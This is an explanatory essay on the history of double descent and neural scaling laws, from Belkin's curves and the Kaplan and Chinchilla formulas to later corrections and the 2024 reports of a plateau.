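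Their answer requires many more unimportant directions in the data than there are examples. Suppose the analyst from the regression example keeps her 100 examples and ten useful features, each with variance 1, and adds 10,000 useless features with a variance of only 0.0001 each. The minimum-norm solution now fits all 100 noisy values exactly. It fits the signal mostly through the useful features because their squared weights then add up to only about 5, whereas fitting the signal through the useless features would take about 500. The useless features absorb the leftover noise, but each one gets a small share and barely affects predictions for new examples. Her expected error is about 0.12, almost as good as the 0.11 she would get from the ten useful features alone. If the useless features had been as strong as the useful ones, they would have taken up much of the signal, as happened with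 1,000 equal features, where the error was 4.61.

The deep-network experiments persuaded some people outside academic theory whom the first paper had not. In December 2019, within weeks of the new result, the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research, led with the work of Nakkiran and colleagues. Shah admitted that he had read Belkin's paper earlier and wrongly dismissed it, because something other than model size changed at the threshold in each of its experiments. He estimated, for example, that reusing weights from smaller networks had lowered accuracy at the threshold from about 85% to about 80%. The new experiments removed his doubt that the effect was real, though he still saw no good explanation for double descent over training time.

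Double descent entered teaching within about three years. In 2021 Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who had co-written the textbook warning about zero training error, added a section on double descent to the second edition of their introductory book, *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*. Tim van Erven (2022), in *Machine Learning Theory 2022 Lecture 7*, showed Dutch master's students the classical trade-off, then Belkin's curve, then the question "Shouldn't the estimation error go through the roof?" Four years later van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, used nearly the same slides and still called the effect a mystery, with small weights as a potential explanation. The Oregon State University course notes that taught the old rule without qualification date from between those two lectures.

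### Is it one curve or two?

Curth and colleagues generalized the doubt about Belkin's curve for trees and forests. They reran Belkin's experiments on methods other than neural networks, varying one kind of complexity at a time. As they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, error followed the usual U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves per tree only reduced error. Double descent appeared when they joined the two curves by adding leaves first and then trees, and they could move or remove the peak by switching to trees earlier.

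The argument is subtler for regression, because there is no visible switch from one way of adding parameters to another. Curth and colleagues proved that past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. It first compresses all the features into n combinations, without using the values to predict, and then runs ordinary regression on those n. Below the threshold, each new feature adds a parameter to fit, while above it the number of fitted parameters stays at n and a new feature only improves the combinations. By controlling the number of fitted parameters and the number of features separately, the group could produce several peaks and choose where they appeared.

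They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each of these methods predicts a weighted sum of the training values. To get the effective number, they squared the weights, added them up, averaged the result over test inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training examples. A method that averages the five nearest of 100 examples gives each of those five a weight of 1/5, so its effective number is 100 × 5 × 1/25 = 20. Belkin's curves turned back into U shapes when plotted against this number.

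The objection succeeds for trees, where the published curve is an artifact of what Belkin's group put on the horizontal axis. It is weaker for regression, where the analyst always chooses the smallest weights among those that fit best, and the switch between the two mechanisms follows from that rule. Curth and colleagues have explained the second descent in regression, but they haven't shown that it isn't real.

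The effective number is not enough to tell which model is better, because it is the variance due to noise, expressed in different units. In the regression example with ten relevant features, it is about 11 for the ten-feature model, over 1,100 for the model with 110 features, and 11 again for the one with 1,000. By this measure the smallest and largest models are equally simple, but the smallest has an error of 0.11 and the largest has an error of 4.61.

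Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks and called them a natural next question. The ResNet18 experiments are hard to explain as a change of axis, because Nakkiran's group varied only the width and trained every network the same way. Width itself may still combine two kinds of complexity.

### Does older theory already cover it?

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The case rests on guarantees that are decades old and don't penalize a model for being able to fit noise. One of them, for error rates, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

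test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here P is the prior probability assigned to the trained model before anyone sees the data. If shorter descriptions get higher probabilities, ln(1/P) is roughly 0.69 times the length in bits of the compressed model. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 1,000 bytes. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 24 percentage points. A network that has memorized random labels in ten classes can't be compressed below about 20,800 bytes, because the labels themselves contain that much information, and its penalty exceeds 100 points. The guarantee therefore separates the two cases that Zhang and colleagues had used to show that the older measures fail. Wilson cites a 2022 result that put an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters.

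This argument is a good reply to anyone who believes that no existing theory could allow for such networks, but it is less convincing as a claim about what people should have expected. The guarantee is useful only if the trained network turns out to be compressible, and nobody can find that out without training it. The earliest informative guarantees for neural networks that Wilson cites date from 2017, after Zhang's experiment. The second descent also depends on larger networks being more compressible after training than smaller ones. Wilson cites evidence that they are, but calls the reason a "fascinating open question".

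Noisy labels are a harder test. If someone replaces 40% of the labels in a two-class problem with coin flips, even the best possible classifier will disagree with 20% of the test labels. Belkin reports that kernel machines, a simpler relative of neural networks, can fit all such noisy training labels and still do nearly that well. But a model that has memorized the noise must contain at least 0.72 bits per example, and the formula's upper bound on its test error is then about 50%, the same as guessing. Wilson can reply that the bound at least rises with the noise, as the actual error does. This doesn't explain why the noise does so little damage, which Bartlett asked in 2019.

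Researchers in 2026 haven't settled on one explanation. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (July 2026) studies the problem in the design of simplified simulations. The papers it cites include a 2025 explanation based on "generalized aliasing" and a 2024 analysis that found no double descent in principal component regression. The 2024 result fits Curth's argument, because principal component regression fixes the number of feature combinations separately from the number of features.

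### Who was contradicted

Double descent did not disprove any theorem, because VC bounds are worst-case guarantees, as *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* points out. But Belkin describes how Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of VC theory, recommended enlarging the class of models only until the fit to the data balanced the penalty for flexibility. Someone who followed that advice would have stopped at the bottom of the first U and never tried the models beyond the peak.

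Benign overfitting contradicts textbooks most directly. Hastie and his co-authors qualified their claim with "typically", but Belkin quotes another book, on nonparametric statistics, that allows no exceptions. It rejects a procedure because its result might pass through every data point and "hence is not a reasonable estimate".

Whether double descent contradicted practitioners' expectations depends on the date. In 2000, Caruana and colleagues wrote that people commonly believed large networks generalize poorly. By 2017, practitioners were teaching each other to build networks big enough to reach zero training error, so a paper showing that such networks can work contradicted little of what they believed. Nakkiran's finding that extra data can make a model worse did contradict their expectations, but few would have encountered the effect because they routinely stopped training early.

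## Smooth scaling laws: what was expected of larger models and what the curves showed

By 2017 practitioners knew that very large networks could work well, but they could rarely say how much better a network would get if they doubled its size or its training data. A scaling law answers that question with a formula, usually a power law:

L = a · x^(−α)

Here L is the loss or error, and x is the amount of data, the number of parameters or the compute. Researchers fit the constants a and α to their measurements.

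Suppose the programmer with the film reviews finds that her network's test error is 20% with 1,000 training reviews, 10% with 4,000 and 5% with 16,000. The error halves each time she quadruples the data, so α is 0.5. Her returns diminish, because the first halving takes 3,000 extra reviews and the second takes 12,000. But the pattern is regular, so she can predict an error of 2.5% with 64,000 reviews.

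Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − α · log x

which is a straight line with slope −α. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a quantity by ten instead of adding a fixed amount, her three measurements lie on such a line, and she can extend it with a ruler. If more data stopped helping, the line would bend until it was horizontal.

### Steep lines or a wall

Learning theorists expected steep lines. When someone estimates how often a coin lands heads from m flips, the typical error is proportional to 1/√m, so four times as many flips halve the error and α is 0.5. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reviewed the theory of learning from examples in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* and found that most of it gave an exponent of 0.5 or 1. The proofs rest on assumptions that real networks often violate, such as a training set much larger than the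 model's capacity, so the exponents are only implied predictions for real speech recognizers or translation programs.

Many practitioners instead expected that larger versions of existing networks would soon stop bringing worthwhile gains, and that further progress would need new ideas. They did not predict a specific exponent. Several prominent people wrote or publicly stated some version of this view between 2017 and 2019.

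In a 2017 paper proposing a new architecture called capsule networks, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors warned that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". They argued that convolutional networks would need exponentially more feature detectors or exponentially more labelled images to recognize objects from new viewpoints. On December 18 of that year, François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the Keras software library, said that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech.

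The psychologist Gary Marcus quoted both of them a few weeks later in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall" and would have to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence, partly because it needed so much data and learned superficial patterns. In an experiment he cites, adding a distracting sentence to each passage cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering models from 75% to 36%. Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for other techniques.

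Jerome Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, said in a July 2019 talk that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing they could afford for one experiment, though more computing still brought gains (Slashdot, *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says*). In a *Wired* interview that December, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), he said that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and might be in seven figures, but would not reach nine or ten because nobody could afford that, which meant "we're going to hit the wall."

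The same month, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. On a slide in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he asked whether it is enough to grow datasets, models and computer speed, and added "Just get a bigger brain?" On the same slide he listed reasons for doubt, including stupid errors and how many examples networks need.

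These statements are public and their dates are known, but most are hard to judge right or wrong, and none is about the loss of a language model. Hinton and Chollet had vision or speech in mind, while Marcus and Bengio were writing about human-like intelligence. Pesenti's forecast is the most specific, and it has held up poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system now costs nine figures to develop, though that covers more than a single experiment.

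It is harder to say how common the belief was. Only 17% of the NLP researchers in the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues thought scale would be enough, so doubters were probably a majority before 2020 too. But someone could doubt that scale was enough and still expect larger models to keep improving.

### Curves that did not level off

Evidence that improvement would not soon level off had been accumulating since 2001. Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft wanted a better grammar checker, and they decided to see what more data would do before working on better algorithms. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) uses the task of choosing between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the right answers, so the data needed no hand labeling. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, a thousand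 times more than anyone had used for this task, and trained four simple learning methods on larger and larger portions.

In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill explained that they were looking for the point at which the methods would stop benefiting from more data. They had not reached it at a billion words. As the data grew from a million words to a billion, the error fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". If both declines followed power laws, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09, far below 0.5. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its time and money between algorithms and data. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested that advice and found that even a billion words of text did not give stable estimates of some words' frequency.

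Sixteen years later, researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University made a similar complaint about computer vision. Over five years, processors had become more powerful and networks larger, but almost everyone still trained on the million images of ImageNet. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 300 million automatically labeled images, with about a fifth of the labels wrong, and then fine-tuned it on standard tasks. Performance rose logarithmically with the amount of data, gaining roughly the same number of points each time the data grew by a given factor.

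An earlier study had reported a plateau at 100 million images. Sun and colleagues suspected that its data were noisier and, more importantly, that its networks were too small to benefit. In their own tests of object detection, the larger dataset improved a 152-layer network by 3 points and a 50-layer network by only 1.87. A researcher who enlarged only the dataset could therefore conclude that the method had reached its limit when only that network had.

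Their logarithmic law can't hold forever, because accuracy would eventually pass 100%. Over a limited range, though, it is hard to tell from a power law. In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu reported power laws in four fields. They trained networks on subsets of the data, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the best network size for each subset. This took about 50 years of processor time.

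| Task | What they measured | Exponent | Growth in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | Share of wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Character error rate | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German-English translation | Error per token | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling by character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling by word | Loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
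| Typical theory | Error | 0.5 or 1 | 4 times or 2 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents, and its larger entries are valid only if the lines continue far beyond the data. When the group kept the size of a translation network fixed, as in the theory, the exponents were 0.30 and 0.36, closer to 0.5, but the curve levelled off as the network ran out of capacity.

The slope hardly depended on the design of the network. For predicting words, Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and were then the standard design, with another type of recurrent network. Deeper LSTMs were about 1.5% worse, but the lines were parallel. For predicting characters, a better training algorithm lowered the line by about 5% with almost no change in slope. At that slope, achieving the same improvement with data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data.

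One reason for caution is that some of the largest networks did worse than the straight-line trend predicted. The group treated this as a sign of poor tuning, adjusted the training settings, and usually closed much of the gap. That was sensible engineering, but it makes the trend harder to refute.

None of these studies gave a formula for changing the size of the network and the amount of data together. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, supplied one that September. In its simplest form, for n examples and m parameters, it is

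error = a · n^(−α) + b · m^(−β) + c

where c is a floor that no amount of data or size can remove. If n stays fixed while m grows, the middle term shrinks toward zero and the error levels off, as in the study that stopped improving at 100 million images.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a version of this formula on nine datasets of images and text. In one test they fitted it only to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the errors of larger ones. The mean deviation was 4.5% on ImageNet and 0.5% on a collection of Wikipedia text. They had already trained the larger networks when they made these predictions, but they did not use those results to fit the formula.

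### OpenAI's three formulas

In January 2020 ten researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper that made scaling laws famous. They trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their parameter counts left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and record their positions, because including them made the trend much less clear.

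They reported a separate formula for each quantity that might limit a model:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, and its formula assumes ample data and training time. D is the number of training tokens, and its formula assumes a large model whose training stops when test loss stops falling. C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and its formula assumes the best model size for that compute budget. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

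The lines were straight over about six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute, with no sign of bending at the top. The data law covers little more than two orders of magnitude, so the evidence for it is weaker. The slope in parameters was the same when the group tested the models on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not been trained on. The group saw no double descent peak, but they stopped training early, which tends to hide one.

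The shape of the network mattered little. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a 48-layer model with about the same number of parameters. That gap is larger than it sounds, because by the group's formula it takes about 1.5 times as many parameters to lower the loss by 3%, but it is still small for such a drastic change in shape.

Changing the type of network mattered more. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but did worse on later tokens, where the model has more text to draw on.

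### What a larger model buys

For a model with 100 million parameters and all the data it can use, the first formula gives a loss of 2.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of 5.9% for the correct next token.

If she doubles the parameters, the loss is multiplied by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, and falls to 2.68. The typical probability rises to 6.8%. With ten times the original parameters, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, and falls to 2.38. The typical probability rises to 9.3%. The other two formulas work the same way.

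| What grows | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from multiplying it by ten | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5.1% | 16.1% | 9,100 times |
| Data | 6.4% | 19.6% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 3.4% | 10.9% | 1 million times |

These returns are better than they look, because part of the loss can never be removed. Nobody can predict with certainty what a writer will say next. Kaplan and colleagues didn't know how large that part was, but they made a speculative estimate of 1.7, based on the point where their formulas begin to contradict each other. If that is right, only 1.13 of the original 2.83 was removable, and the tenfold larger model removes 40% of that 1.13. The group suggested that even a small reduction in the removable loss might greatly improve what a model can do.

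The contradiction arises because the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. It appears at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and the researchers expected their laws to fail at or before that point. They also admitted having no solid theory for any of the laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

The formulas also led to the advice that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems odd when the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this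 advice in 2022.

### What was surprising and what was not

Researchers expected more data to help, and in 2017 Hestness and colleagues called it "widely believed" that larger models with more data should be more accurate. Theorists had derived the power-law form decades earlier. Diminishing returns were also expected, and a power law has them by definition. Chollet's phrase therefore fits the curves fairly well, but the curves show no wall, at least for the loss of language models up to 1.5 billion parameters.

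Hestness and colleagues described it as surprising that a power law appeared in every one of their tests, across different tasks, networks and training methods. They wrote this after seeing the results, but Banko and Brill had earlier looked for the point where more data would stop helping, which shows that the question was open. Kaplan and colleagues then extended the finding from data to parameters and compute, over a far wider range.

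The small exponents contradicted theory more directly, although part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.066 is probably due to how the exponents are defined. Theory's exponents usually describe how fast the error approaches its floor, while the language model fits left out the floor, which makes the exponent smaller. This can't explain the whole gap, because the translation fits included a floor and still gave exponents of 0.30 and 0.36.

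The finding that architecture mattered little was the most awkward for researchers who had spent their careers designing architectures, and it has held up least well as a general claim. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) cites a 2022 comparison in which the standard Transformer scaled better than its rivals, although some of them did better at particular sizes. Choosing a Transformer over another architecture may therefore matter a lot, even if the Transformer's shape matters little.

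### Who had expected it

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had proved "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He attributed this mainly to computation getting cheaper. Researchers who built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs did better in the short run, he wrote, but were later overtaken by methods that could use more computing power. He complained that the field had still not learned this lesson.

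Sutton was right about the direction ten months before OpenAI's paper, but his essay is an argument from history, with no curve, exponent or forecast about language models. Its lesson would also have held if progress had come in irregular jumps, or from a general method other than the Transformer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed it within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019).

Others shared Sutton's optimism, but they are harder to identify. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reports that at NeurIPS Bengio attributed the idea that a bigger brain might be enough to "some people", so the view was common enough to argue against. Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors, was also first author of a 2016 speech-recognition paper that, according to Hestness and colleagues, shows power-law gains from more data. He plausibly expected the same for language, though the speech paper makes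 no forecast about language models.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu have the best claim to anticipating the result in writing. They advised developers that simply scaling up data and models was likely to improve accuracy predictably, and they gave exponents of 0.06 to 0.09 for language models. Two years later, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured an exponent of 0.095 for data, using a different architecture and different text. The two groups disagreed about how much data a larger model needs. The Baidu group found that the best model size grew more slowly than the dataset, so doubling the model's size required more than twice as much data. The OpenAI group concluded that it required less than twice as much.

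## Scaling laws: reception, correction and how far they have held

The power laws that Hestness and colleagues published in 2017 seem to have had little effect on how anyone built language models. Kaplan and colleagues cited them in 2020 as perhaps the closest work to their own. But in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) credited Kaplan's group with the first predictable relationship between model size and loss, and did not mention Hestness in their review of earlier scaling research. Part of the reason for the neglect may be that, under the 2017 power laws, halving a language model's loss would take 39,000 times as much data, which gave managers little reason to buy more computers.

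OpenAI acted on Kaplan's curves within months. In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues, including all ten members of Kaplan's group, presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They cited the scaling laws as their reason to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. They trained it on 300 billion tokens.

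OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-3, some with as few as 100,000 parameters, and plotted loss against compute. The power law held for another two orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure. Kaplan's group had published the trend in January, so this was a forecast that could have failed. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute, close to the point, very roughly 10,000, by which the group expected its laws to fail.

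Other companies followed, and by early 2022 AI21 Labs had trained a model with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind one with 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia one with 530 billion, all on roughly 300 billion tokens. Forecasters relied on the same advice. The online post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* called 300 billion tokens "inefficiently much data" for the GPT-3 family. By Hoffmann's later estimates, that was right for the seven smaller models in the main comparison but badly wrong for GPT-3 itself, which should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion.

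### How much data a larger model needs

DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, gave an early sign of a problem with the scaling laws. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) plots loss against model size on a range of texts. Models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fell roughly on a straight line, but Gopher was noticeably off the line on many of the texts, though not on a collection of books. The researchers wrote that either Gopher had trained too little or the power law did not hold at that size.

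Hoffmann's group at DeepMind worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less data. Hoffmann and Kaplan both assumed that the best number of parameters grows as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^b, where C is compute and a + b = 1, but they disagreed about the values of a and b.

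| Estimate | a (parameters) | b (data) | Best use of 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times the parameters, 3.5 times the data |
| Hoffmann, from training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times, 10 times |
| Hoffmann, from fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5 times, 10.5 times |
| Hoffmann, from a fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8 times, 12 times |

Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In their fixed-budget method, they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute each, so smaller models trained for longer. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They tracked how that size changed across nine compute budgets.

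They estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about the same compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
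| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and its larger training set was more likely to contain the test questions. Cost also limited the group to two runs at this scale. Still, Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on only four.

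A formula of the kind that Rosenfeld and colleagues used in 2019, with N parameters and D tokens, shows what Gopher lacked:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to the loss floor of 1.82, and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, both figures are about 0.08. The predicted loss falls only from 2.00 for Gopher to 1.97 for Chinchilla, but a small change in loss can matter a lot for test scores.

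Those constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, because Hoffmann's own were wrong. Besiroglu's group refitted the formula to 240 data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs. Hoffmann's version implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which had trained on 20. Its error bars were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed that the error occurred because a setting had made the fitting program stop too early. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods, so the correction strengthened the main result.

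Twenty tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but it applies only to getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers train small models on far more tokens than this because small models are cheaper to run once they have users. Even a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu's group also cites a 2024 study which found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data.

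### Why the first exponent was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate during training. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same long schedule in every run, so when they measured a model early, its updates were still large and it performed worse than it would have if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann's group had reason to suspect the schedule, but they never showed that it changed the exponent.

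In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table shows their results on one of two datasets, and the results on the other were similar.

| Set-up | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Plus the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
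| Plus a shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Plus a learning rate that falls over each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up, with other settings tuned for each size | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's group measured 0.88 before adjusting for the number of examples in each update. The last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for each token, takes up to 90% of the computation in the smallest models, but Kaplan's group left it out of their count. The warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model Kaplan's group trained, and some small models should have finished training before it ended. The falling learning rate, which had been the suspected cause, made little difference.

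Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation with almost no model training. They took Hoffmann's formula as true and calculated what Kaplan's group would have measured. Kaplan's parameter counts omit the tables that convert tokens into numbers. In Hoffmann's models, those tables double the total for a network with 10 million other parameters, but add only about 5% for one with a billion. So as a small model grows, the parameters Kaplan counted grow proportionally faster than the total. Simulated models in Kaplan's size range gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on whose constants they used. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.74 when they left the tables out of the count and 0.49 when they included them.

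Leaving out the embedding tables to get a clearer trend was sensible, but it helped produce bad advice on which companies spent a great deal of money. The two 2024 papers differ on how much of Kaplan's error this omission explains. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, while in Porian's runs the related correction for the last layer accounts for about two fifths of the change. Both papers reject Hoffmann's explanation. Teaching has been slow to reflect these findings. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still attributes the error to training runs that had not converged.

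### GPT-4's loss

The longest extrapolation with a published result is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, staff predicted its final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. They fitted the formula aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the floor that Kaplan's formulas lacked, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On the published graph, GPT-4's loss falls almost exactly on the predicted curve.

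OpenAI made this forecast before the result was known, but outsiders learned of it only after it had succeeded, and a company might not have published a prediction that failed. Nobody else can redo the fit, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, and its graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. But the company did rely on such predictions, since tuning the settings of so large a model by trial and error was impractical.

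### Fits that outsiders can't check

Secrecy at large companies is only part of the problem. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a formula.

| What the paper supplies | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Description of how the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
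| Scores or saved models | 17 |

The trouble over Kaplan's parameter counts shows that a missing definition can be a serious problem. Only 13 of the surveyed papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, and the survey found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law can be trusted.

Li and colleagues also refitted existing data and trained models of their own to see how much such choices matter. The best ratio at large budgets came out below 18 tokens per parameter when they used only models with at most 18, and above 22 when they used only models with at least 22. Training only models near an expected ratio can therefore appear to confirm it. The starting guess for the fit also affected the result. On the data from Hoffmann's graph, a search that began from Hoffmann's constants ended close to them, although other starting points led to a better fit.

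None of this casts much doubt on the basic finding that loss falls smoothly with scale, which many groups have reproduced. But an exponent from a single paper is weak grounds for a billion-dollar decision.

### The reported plateau

A falling loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The sceptical online post *larger language models may disappoint you* asks how many tenfold increases in scale it takes to make a model noticeably smarter. If it takes one, scaling laws are useful for planning, but if it takes a hundred, the loss could keep falling exactly as predicted without benefiting anyone.

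In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the gains from building larger models were shrinking. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At NeurIPS that December, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

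These reports described how good the models seemed, and none showed a loss curve departing from its trend. Even if the loss follows the trend exactly, people will be disappointed, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before. By Besiroglu's formula, each increase removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Chinchilla's loss is 0.16 above the floor, so the first tenfold increase lowers it by 0.05, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.02.

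OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the company reported scores of 9% for its earlier model GPT-4o, 37% for GPT-4.5 and 87% for o3-mini. OpenAI had trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it was far cheaper to use than GPT-4.5. The larger pretrained model was still much better than its predecessor, but for mathematics, training a model to reason was now a better use of money.

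Gains of this kind should be plotted on separate curves from pretraining. Sengupta and colleagues describe one for computation at the time of use. If a model gets k attempts at each problem, the share of problems that it solves at least once, S, roughly follows log S = −a · k^(−b), with a and b positive. They also cite evidence that a small model with a clever search can be more cost-effective than a large model that answers once. Reinforcement learning behaves differently again, and no public formula for it is as widely accepted as Hoffmann's is for pretraining. So neither higher mathematics scores in 2025 or 2026 nor the success of reasoning models shows whether pretraining loss was still following its trend.

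The direct evidence from 2026 is favourable but limited. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the loss and best model size of standard language models again followed approximate power laws over the compute budgets it tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers still get better performance from larger models and also gain from longer reasoning. Sutskever was right that the field would look beyond pretraining, but the 2024 reports did not mean that AI progress was stalling. Few people outside the companies that train the largest models know whether those models' losses still follow the predicted curves.

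### Why power laws?

Kaplan's group compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without reference to its molecules, and hoped that someone would find a theory to explain the formulas. Researchers have now proposed several.

Yasaman Bahri, Kaplan and three co-authors treat training examples as points scattered over a surface with d dimensions. A network does well near the points and less well in the gaps between them. Filling the gaps takes far more points when d is large, so the scaling exponent should be inversely proportional to d. Researchers can test this on artificial data, where they choose d themselves. Testing it on English is much harder because there is no agreed way to measure how many dimensions English has.

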